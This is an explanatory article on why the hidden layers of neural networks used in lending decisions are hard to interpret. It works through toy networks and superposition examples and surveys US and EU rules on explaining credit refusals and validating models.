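# The limits of interpreting hidden layers of deep neural networks used in lending decisions

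## How a neural network turns a loan application into a decision

A neural network is a mathematical model made of successive layers of simple calculations, and some lenders use one to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The network takes the application as a list of numbers, such as income, card balances and missed payments, and produces a single number. It does this through one or more hidden layers, whose values it computes from the inputs and then uses to compute the result. No one at the lender chooses what those hidden values measure. A training procedure adjusts the network's constants until its outputs fit the records of past loans, and the hidden values take whatever form improves the fit. A lender can therefore see every number behind a refusal and still be unable to explain what the hidden values mean. Interpreting a hidden layer means trying to explain them, which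 matters in lending because applicants, bank examiners and the lender's own risk staff all have reasons to ask why a model scored someone as it did.

The network outputs a probability of default, which *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines as the likelihood that a borrower will default over a fixed horizon. A common convention sets the horizon at one year and counts 90 days of arrears as default.

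FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide for non-specialists from a US nonprofit, describes how lenders usually turn a probability of default into a decision. The lender sorts applicants into risk tiers by that probability and chooses which tiers to approve, based on its appetite for risk and market conditions. If it prices by risk, it charges riskier tiers more. It also uses the same assessment to set the loan amount or credit limit. The cut-off between approval and refusal is therefore a business choice made outside the model. Two lenders with identical networks can treat the same applicant differently, and a lender can start refusing applicants it would previously have approved without changing its network.

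A lender can decide whom to approve using a model that only ranks applicants correctly by risk, but to set interest rates it needs the predicted probabilities of default to be roughly accurate. Suppose a default costs the lender 60% of the balance. If the probability of default is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3% of the amount lent, and the interest has to cover that as well as funding costs and profit. If the probability is 10%, the expected loss is 6%.

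### The scorecard

The traditional model for this job is the scorecard, which lenders usually build with logistic regression. It gives each input its own points and adds them up. Take three inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1 so that 1 is the riskiest value: utilisation *u* (how much of the available credit the applicant is using), missed payments *m*, and shortness of credit history *a*. An invented scorecard might be

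score = −3 + 2*u* + 3*m* + *a*

An applicant with *u* = 0.9, *m* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.4 gets 1.8 for utilisation, 1.8 for missed payments and 0.4 for a short history. Subtracting 3 from the total gives a score of 1.0, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns into a probability of 0.73. A higher score always means more risk here, although consumer credit scores usually give safe borrowers high numbers. In practice lenders round the points and assign them by band, so that a loan officer can look up the points for utilisation above 80%.

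Each line of a scorecard can be read on its own. For example, the amount that missed payments add to the score doesn't depend on anything else in the application.

### A network with one hidden layer

Now put a hidden layer with two units between the same three inputs and the score:

h1 = ReLU(*u* + *m* − 1)

h2 = ReLU(*u* + *a* − 0.5)

*z* = −2 + 4h1 + 2h2

probability of default = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

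ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Working through the lines from top to bottom is called the forward pass, and every network in this field computes its output this way, but with far more lines. Training would set the constants in a real network, but the ones here are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and the resulting probabilities are higher than most lenders would ever see.

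Applicant A is the person above, with *u* = 0.9, *m* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.4. For A, h1 is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5 and h2 is 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.8. The score *z* is −2 + 2 + 1.6 = 1.6, and the probability is 0.83.

Applicant B has the same utilisation and length of history as A but has never missed a payment, so *u* = 0.9, *m* = 0 and *a* = 0.4. *u* + *m* − 1 is now −0.1, so ReLU sets h1 to 0. The other unit is still 0.8. The score is −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, and the probability is 0.40. A lender with a cut-off at 0.5 refuses A and approves B.

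So far, a scorecard could do the same. The network differs from a scorecard when we consider two more applicants, who match A and B except that they use little of their available credit.

| Applicant | *u* | *m* | *a* | Scorecard score | Network score *z* | Network probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Low utilisation, missed payments | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
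| Low utilisation, none missed | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 | 0.17 |

In the scorecard column, missed payments add 1.8 at either level of utilisation. In the network column, they add 2.0 when utilisation is high and nothing when it is low, because h1 stays at zero until *u* and *m* together exceed 1. A scorecard cannot reproduce this pattern, whatever points it assigns, because it must add the same amount for the step from *m* = 0 to *m* = 0.6 at both levels of utilisation. The pattern could make sense in lending, since missed payments may reflect distress in someone near their limit but forgetfulness in someone with small balances.

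A modeller who suspected this could add a line to the scorecard for "high utilisation together with missed payments", and the result would be readable again. But someone has to think of that combination first. Training can produce hundreds of combinations that nobody has thought of, without labelling them.

The same network can also be written as four small scorecards, with the applicant's own figures determining which one applies. Each hidden unit is either at zero or above it, and once it is clear which, the ReLUs drop out and the score is an ordinary sum. For A, with both units above zero, the score is −7 + 6*u* + 4*m* + 2*a*. For B, with only h2 above zero, it is −3 + 2*u* + 2*a*, which doesn't include missed payments. If only h1 is above zero, the score is −6 + 4*u* + 4*m*, and if neither is, it is −2 for everyone. Four scorecards are few enough to write down and check, but a layer of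 fifty units allows up to 2^50 combinations, about a thousand trillion. No lender has that many applicants, so most of the combinations never occur, but those that do are still too many for anyone to read.

Further layers take hidden values as their inputs. A second layer might contain h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), which is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. Since h1 and h2 are already combinations of other values, explaining what h3 measures requires first explaining what they measure. Combining values in this way gives a deep network its flexibility, but each layer also makes the hidden values harder to relate to the application form.

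### Activations, representations and directions

A hidden unit's activation is the number it takes for a given applicant. The activation of h1, for example, is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. An applicant's representation at a layer is the full list of activations in that layer. The list gives the coordinates of a point in space, so A is at (0.5, 0.8) and B is at (0, 0.8). The space has one dimension for each unit, and distance and position mean the same thing in two hundred dimensions as in two.

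The two low-utilisation applicants in the table have the same hidden-layer representation, (0, 0.2), although one has missed payments and the other has none. The hidden layer discards information as well as combining it, and no later calculation can recover this difference. Different representations can also produce the same score. An applicant with *u* = 0.9, *m* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.6 scores 1.6, the same as A, but has a different representation, (0.4, 1.0).

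A direction in this space is a fixed mix of units, with one weight for each unit. The example network's output uses the weights (4, 2). Along that direction, A lies at 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 and B lies at 1.6. The gap of 2.0 equals the difference between their scores. Directions matter because a network can represent a useful quantity as a mix of many units even when no single unit corresponds to it.

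### Three questions about one refusal

Someone who asks why the network refused A may be asking any of three questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

Which inputs moved the score depends on the applicant used for comparison. In a comparison with B, missed payments account for the whole gap of 2.0. In a comparison with the low-utilisation applicant who has the same missed payments, utilisation accounts for the gap of 3.2. Both answers are correct. The reason codes that US lenders give refused applicants, which are standard phrases for the principal reasons, address this question of which inputs moved the score.

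A short label for a hidden unit can be wrong for some applicants. If h1 is called "heavy borrowing with missed payments" and h2 "heavy borrowing with a short history", the label for h2 is wrong for an applicant with *u* = 0.9 and the longest possible history, *a* = 0, who still gets an h2 of 0.4. The unit measures a sum, which can get large in more than one way. This problem arises even with two units and hand-picked constants. FinRegLab calls such intermediate values "latent features" and points out that they are not unique to opaque models, since underwriters have long computed ratios such as debt to income. They become harder to interpret when an algorithm designs them. In FinRegLab's example, a model's three most important features are all latent and all depend on the applicant's total debt, number of credit cards and credit score, which makes it very hard to tell how any one of those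 attributes affects the prediction.

In the example, the whole network's procedure is the list of four formulas, which anyone could use to predict the score of an applicant the network has never processed. Knowing only that missed payments led to A's rejection would not be enough to do this. A person who knew only that would wrongly expect missed payments to count against the low-utilisation applicant as well.

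Banks do not distinguish between these questions either. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025, and its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice. Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could explain an output by its risk drivers but not the detailed decision process. All of this is the banks' own account, which the ECB did not assess.

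### How widely lenders use neural networks

Most lenders that score applicants with machine learning seem to use methods other than neural networks, usually gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees (chains of if-then questions about the applicant), each correcting the errors of those before it.

American lenders have used machine learning for some time. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) estimated that such models effectively decided the applications of tens of thousands of consumers and small business owners every week. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of industry respondents were at pilot stage or beyond with AI for credit risk modelling. That figure includes pilots and every kind of AI, so it is only a loose upper limit on the share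 with a neural network in production.

Surveys that distinguish model types suggest that tree-based models are the most common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of reported AI uses. Transformer-based models, the family that includes large language models, came next with 10%, and traditional neural networks were one of many smaller groups. The survey covers insurance, payments and fund management as well as lending. The most relevant evidence comes from the ECB workshops, where 10 of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that these banks mainly used tree-based models for scoring and neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. They warn against generalising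 from so small a sample. The banks often ran the new models alongside their older tools. People made most of the decisions with the models' support, although small retail loans were sometimes processed automatically.

Scorecards are most entrenched in the models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital. *AI, credit risk management and data protection*, an undated article from the Spanish business school Esade, cites the European Banking Authority's finding that most banks with permission to use their own capital models rely on regression. In its undated *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, the French banking federation (FBF) gave the authority two reasons: more sophisticated models are hard to interpret and implement, and banks cannot be sure that the regulator will accept them. FinRegLab gives a similar reason for the limited use of neural networks in underwriting,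 and adds that they can need vast amounts of data and a long time to train.

Neural networks offer only a modest gain in accuracy on ordinary application data. A lender might accept these drawbacks for a larger gain. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, two of them proprietary, and measured each method by its AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

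| Method | Mean AUC over 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 |
| Plain neural network | 0.740 |
| T2G-Former, the best network trained on each dataset | 0.749 |
| CatBoost, the best gradient boosting model | 0.750 |

A plain network thus puts about 25 more pairs in every thousand in the right order than logistic regression does, and boosted trees do slightly better than that. TabNet, a network designed for tables, scored 0.714, just below logistic regression. When Baesens and colleagues ranked the best of each family across the datasets, their test found no significant difference between CatBoost, T2G-Former and logistic regression, though with only 14 datasets it would probably miss a small real difference. The benchmark may also somewhat overstate the complex models' advantage, because its logistic regression used standardised raw numbers. A lender's scorecard normally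 sorts each input into bands, which lets it follow curves that a straight line misses.

The plain network looks worse for pricing than its AUC suggests. It ranked applicants better than logistic regression did, but its probabilities were worse. Its log loss, which penalizes confident wrong probabilities, was 0.470, compared with 0.446 for logistic regression (lower is better). Lenders can often correct the probabilities with a separate recalibration step, but they have to know it is needed.

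On this evidence, a lender with a conventional table of application data has little reason to train its own neural network instead of using boosted trees. The case for networks is stronger with other kinds of data. Baesens and colleagues agree with an earlier benchmark by Gunnarsson and colleagues (2021) that the promise of deep learning in credit lies in sources such as text, which a scorecard cannot take in. Some lenders also now feed networks whole histories of account transactions. Even on conventional tables, the case for networks has begun to improve. TabPFN-3, a network that its developers pretrained on many other tables, had the highest mean AUC in the 2026 benchmark, 0.764, without being retrained on each loan dataset.

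## What lenders are required to explain

US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Lenders in the European Union must explain to applicants how an automated procedure used their personal data to reach a result. Bank supervisors examine the model as a whole. None of the main legal texts mentions hidden layers, so whether a lender has to interpret them depends on what it must tell applicants and supervisors, and on how it can show that this information is accurate.

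### Reasons for refused applicants in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. The duty covers "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the core of section 1002.9 of the regulation, which requires the lender to send a written notice with either the specific reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to request them within 60 days.

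The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored and may not leave out any principal factor. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

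A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

When a lender combines a model with human judgement, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A network's score may therefore supply all, some or none of the reasons.

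Where the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies, a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. ECOA requires reasons for the decision itself, and the CFPB states that disclosing the factors behind the score does not satisfy that requirement.

### Choosing the reasons

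The same interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. For applicant A from the invented scorecard, where more points mean more risk, suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Utilisation | Missed payments | Short history |
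|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A's points | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average for all applicants | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, applicant A is 1.0 worse on missed payments and 0.2 worse on utilisation. Compared with all applicants, A is 0.9 worse on missed payments and 1.0 worse on utilisation. The main reason is therefore missed payments under the first comparison and utilisation under the second, and the CFPB accepts either comparison.

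Both methods rely on each factor having its own score, as it does in a scorecard. In the example network, the effect of missed payments depends on utilisation, so missed payments have no score of their own to average. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, but it is hard to see how a lender would show this for a model that assigns no points.

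### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

For three years the CFPB addressed complex models directly. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In an endnote, the agency wrote that explanation methods applied to a finished model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately describe the real ones.

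The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during a review. As of 2 April 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn.

The withdrawal left lenders' main duties in place. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the requirement that those reasons match the factors scored comes from the official interpretation. Neither makes an exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have an official statement that they must validate the explanation method itself, although it is hard to see how they could vouch for their reasons without doing so. Enforcement may have changed more. In the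 same notice, the CFPB said it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, partly because other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists amendments on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, which are lending schemes for disadvantaged groups. The agency's summary on its page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes the same changes, and neither source lists the notice duty among them.

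The change to the rules on disparate impact affects how lenders test their models. A practice has a disparate impact when it appears neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, such as applicants of one race. Regulation B used to recognise such claims through an "effects test", and under the CFPB's interpretation, neutral factors in a credit scoring system could fail it. The agency now holds that ECOA does not allow these claims. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and a lawsuit to overturn it is pending, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article from NCLC, a consumer law centre.

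Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court allows them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The law firm Venable's briefing *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns that private plaintiffs may still try to bring them under ECOA, although no federal appeals court seems to have settled whether they can. States also have their own rules. The law firm Steptoe's analysis *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student lender, partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. An August 2026 newsletter from the law firm Ballard Spahr reports that Illinois has enacted a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

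### What US supervisors look for

Bank examiners can ask a bank about its whole model, beyond the single decision it explains to an applicant. From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on managing model risk. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

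SR 26-2 covers validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limits. As part of validation, a bank evaluates conceptual soundness by assessing and documenting the model's design, construction and testing, including its assumptions and choice of data. With a scorecard, a validator can check whether the points for each input make economic sense. The agencies accept that such theoretical review does not suit every model, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. They don't define interpretability measures in that passage. A ranking of influential inputs seems to qualify as easily as a study of hidden units. A bank could also read the "or" literally and compare its network with a scorecard, without using any interpretability measure.

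The agencies also write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or handles model risk so poorly that it amounts to an unsafe practice.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content such as text, and systems that take actions with some independence) but keeps other AI models in scope, so an ordinary network that predicts default is covered. The footnote defines neither excluded category, so it is less clear whether it excludes a network first trained to generate likely transactions and later adapted to score borrowers.

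The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a vendor selling a model to a bank may withhold the code, data or method, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design. A bank that can only send applications to the vendor and receive scores back cannot study the hidden layers.

State supervisors oversee many lenders that the federal guidance does not cover. On 16 September 2026 their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published an AI guide for examiners. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the guide is a discretionary tool that creates no new legal requirements. It directs examiners to explainability, adverse action notices and proxy discrimination, in which an innocuous input stands in for a protected characteristic. It also states that lenders using AI must still give specific reasons where the law requires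 them.

### Explanations in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, which can include refusals of credit. A lender may make such decisions only in limited cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. In those cases, the lender must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives the applicant a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

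Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice determine how this applies to credit scores. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit bureau argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The bureau's model can therefore fall under Article 22 even if someone at the bank formally makes the final decision.

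In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

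Under Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can request human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. This includes the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also ask the lender to review the decision.

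The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its duties for them are now due to apply from 2 December 2027. The developer must design the system so that the lender can interpret its output, and must document its general logic, main design choices and what it optimises for. Under Article 86, someone adversely affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

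### Whether any duty reaches the hidden layers

None of these duties requires a lender to explain what a hidden unit measures, though some come closer than others.

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Closest it comes to the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Refused applicant | Reasons must match the factors actually scored |
| FCRA | Refused applicant | Key factors behind a credit score |
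| GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive | Applicant | Procedure and logic, in intelligible form |
| AI Act | Lender, authorities and affected person | General logic and design choices |
| SR 26-2 | Bank's own validators and examiners | Optional "interpretability measures" |

There is a good case that the applicant needs only an explanation in terms of the inputs. Suppose the lender using the example network refuses anyone with a probability of default above 0.5. It can rerun A's application with different figures and find that A would have passed with missed payments at 0.2 instead of 0.6, or with utilisation at 0.63 instead of 0.9. Given these results, A can then see what to check for errors and what to improve. This closely resembles the explanation the Court of Justice suggested. A description of h1 and h2 would add little that A could use.

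This argument depends on having inputs that a person can recognise. If a network takes in thousands of account transactions, a single card payment is an input, but naming it would hardly explain a refusal. The lender has to group the transactions into something like "irregular income" and then show that the network used that pattern. Even with ordinary inputs, it can be unclear what counts as a factor. If a lender divides debt by income and scores the ratio, the ratio is a factor it scored. A hidden unit also combines inputs before the final score, but the CFPB's interpretation does not address whether such a combination could count as a factor. Lenders can probably name the inputs separately, because the rules do not require them to explain how a factor mattered.

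Validators have more reason to examine the hidden layers. Someone who tested the example network only on applicants with low utilisation would conclude that missed payments don't matter, a mistake they could catch by reading the formula for h1. Wider testing would also catch it, but no one can test every combination of inputs to a large network, and faults may lie in combinations that were rare in the training data. Banks therefore have a reason to want readable hidden layers, but the law doesn't require them, since SR 26-2 allows banks to rely on benchmarking and on comparing predictions with actual defaults.

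A lender can test for discrimination in the form of disparate impact by comparing outcomes between groups, which requires scores and group membership but nothing from inside the network. Disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, is harder to rule out. A network that never receives an applicant's sex might still infer it from spending categories and adjust the score based on that inference. An adverse action notice could then list those categories accurately without revealing why they affected the score. Tests on the hidden layer might detect the inference, but it is unclear whether a US court would consider it disparate treatment if no one at the lender intended it.

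## Why hidden units have no fixed meaning

A bank's validators probably can't describe in one line what each hidden unit in their network measures, and any such description probably won't stay true after the bank retrains the network. Training shapes hidden units only through their effect on the output, so two networks with the same output can have quite different hidden layers.

### Identical scores from different hidden layers

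The example network's score was *z* = −2 + 4h1 + 2h2, with h1 = ReLU(*u* + *m* − 1). A little algebra changes this hidden layer and leaves every score as it was. Any number *x* satisfies ReLU(*x*) = *x* + ReLU(−*x*), and *u* + *m* equals ReLU(*u* + *m*) because neither input is ever negative. It follows that

4·ReLU(*u* + *m* − 1) = 4·ReLU(*u* + *m*) + 4·ReLU(1 − *u* − *m*) − 4

A modeller can therefore replace h1 with two units, g1 = ReLU(*u* + *m*) and g2 = ReLU(1 − *u* − *m*). The score becomes *z* = −6 + 4g1 + 4g2 + 2h2.

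| Applicant | h1 (original) | g1 (rewritten) | g2 (rewritten) | Score *z* in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Low utilisation, missed payments | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Low utilisation, none missed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.6 |

In the original network, h1 rises above zero only for A, the riskiest of the four applicants. In the rewritten one, g2 is zero for A and highest for an applicant with low utilisation and no missed payments. Its weight is +4, so it adds 2.8 points of risk for this applicant, but g1 adds another 1.2 and the lower constant subtracts 4, so the net effect is zero. A validator who read g2 alone would wrongly conclude that the network penalises this applicant for borrowing little and paying on time.

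The two hidden layers also hold different information. In the original network, the two low-utilisation applicants share the representation (0, 0.2). In the rewritten network, their representations are (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), so the hidden layer now shows which of them had missed payments, although this doesn't affect either score. The rewritten network has three hidden units and the original has two, but a lender that trained a three-unit network could end up with either version, because the original is equivalent to a three-unit network with one unit unused.

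Two simpler changes leave the output of any ReLU network the same. A modeller can reorder the units in a layer, together with their connections, and 50 units have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders. They can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten. If h1 becomes ReLU(10*u* + 10*m* − 10), with a weight of 0.4 instead of 4, A's activation rises from 0.5 to 5, and the unit still adds 2.0 to the score. Neither change causes much trouble for a validator who knows about it and multiplies each activation by its outgoing weight. But a file note that "unit 7 above 3 means financial distress" is worthless once the bank retrains the network.

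Layers without a ReLU can be rewritten even more freely. Some networks turn a category, such as an occupation, into a short list of numbers before any ReLU applies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply any reversible linear mixture to such a list and undo it in the weights that follow, which changes every dimension but leaves the model's outputs the same. A ReLU rules out most such mixtures because it acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues think this may encourage meaningful quantities to line up with single units, but the rewriting of h1 shows that it doesn't force them to. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which favours some versions of a network over others regardless of how easy they are to interpret.

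The inside of a network can vary even more if only its decisions, and not its scores, have to match. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any yes-or-no classifier there is another that makes the same decisions but whose score responds to small changes in the inputs in almost any way, except close to the cut-off. For example, the example lender's model refuses everyone with a score above 0. A second model could give each applicant the first one refuses a score of 2 − *m*, and each applicant it approves a score of −1 − *m*, where *m*, the measure of missed payments, lies between 0 and 1. Every refused applicant would still score above 0 and every approved one below it, but more missed payments would now lower the measured risk on both sides of the cut-off. Training on real loans would penalize the second model for its absurd probabilities,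 so the theorem establishes only what is possible when decisions match, and experiments are needed to find out how much trained networks actually differ.

### Too many combinations to label

Even if a bank never retrained its network, someone would still have to describe each hidden unit in words. Nalborski (2025) counts how many phrases that might take in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, a presentation from FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores. The count is for units that use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. Each input's contribution to the unit, its value times its weight, is low, middling or high. A unit with two inputs therefore has 3² = 9 combinations, one with three inputs has 27, and one with six has 3⁶ = 729, which Nalborski calls intractable for any human to codify.

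Even a hidden unit with two inputs is a little awkward to describe in words. In FICO's example, a unit combines the number of collections of $500 or more with the age of the applicant's credit. When both raise risk, the unit can be described as "many collections and a short credit history". When one raises risk and the other lowers it, the right phrase depends on which effect is larger. Two of the unit's nine states (three for each input) therefore need two phrases each, which brings the total to eleven. In an ordinary network, every first-layer unit takes in every input, so with 20 inputs each unit has 3^20 states, or about 3.5 billion.

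FICO has a commercial reason to stress this number, since it has applied for patents on networks whose units have very few inputs. The count measures the work of writing stock phrases in advance, which is a narrower problem than understanding the unit. A six-input unit is still one line of arithmetic, and many of its 729 states may never occur or may need the same phrase. But the narrower problem still matters to a lender that has to send refused applicants a stock phrase.

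Depth makes matters worse in a way that this count leaves out. Take a single input, utilisation, and a layer of two units that together compute

*t*(*u*) = 2·ReLU(*u*) − 4·ReLU(*u* − 0.5)

As utilisation *u* goes from 0 to 1, the first layer's output *t* rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. A second layer can apply the same function to *t*. Its result is 0.8 for applicants with utilisation of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8, so no short label fits that value. Each further layer doubles the number of rises and falls, so ten layers of two units each can produce 1,024 of them. A single layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21 straight segments, because its output can bend at most 20 times.

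These constants are contrived, and a network trained on loans is unlikely to learn such a zigzag, because risk mostly rises with utilisation. The example shows only that depth can scramble an input this way. A validator would have to measure how much this happens in the units of a real lending network.

### Several features in one unit

A unit can also be hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They explain them mainly by superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

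Suppose a network has two units in which to store three facts about an applicant: a past bankruptcy, a disputed debt and a recent move from abroad. There are too few units for each fact to have its own, a point that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes with three colours and two dimensions. The network can instead give each fact a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Bankruptcy gets the direction (0, 1), the disputed debt (0.87, −0.5) and the move (−0.87, −0.5). The second coordinate is never zero, so the second unit responds to all three facts.

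The two units add up the directions of the features that are present. They have no ReLU, so their values can be negative. To read a feature back, a later layer calculates how far the representation lies along that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the general formulas for this toy model. The stored representation is *x* = *Wf*, where *f* is the list of features and *W* is the table of their directions. The features read back are ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*), where the constants *b* are zero in this example.

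Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5. A bankruptcy alone therefore gives 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and the ReLU turns this into the correct output, (1, 0, 0). The output is wrong when more than one feature is present.

| What is true of the applicant | Activations of the two units | Read back (bankruptcy, dispute, move) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
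| Bankruptcy | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Bankruptcy and disputed debt | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When two features are present, each is recovered at half its strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the applicant looks the same as someone with none of them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same triangle of directions for features of unequal strength. Values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 are recovered as 0.3, 0 and 0.

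Whether the triangle produces less error than dropping a feature depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability *p*, and error is the total squared error of the values read back. If the network gives two features a unit each and drops the third, the error is 1 whenever the third is present, which averages *p*. The triangle's error is 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If each feature occurs in 1% of applicants, the average error is 0.01 for dropping a feature and about 0.00015 for the triangle, or some 66 times smaller. If each occurs in 60%, dropping a feature gives the smaller average error, 0.6 compared with 0.86.

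Elhage and colleagues observed the same switch in networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

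Features arranged in a pentagon need the constants *b* because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. One feature at full strength therefore also produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. Setting every constant to −0.31 removes the false readings but cuts the true one from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes trained toy models making this trade-off, in which they suppress small, rare interference but shrink the real values. More dimensions leave far more room, because although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

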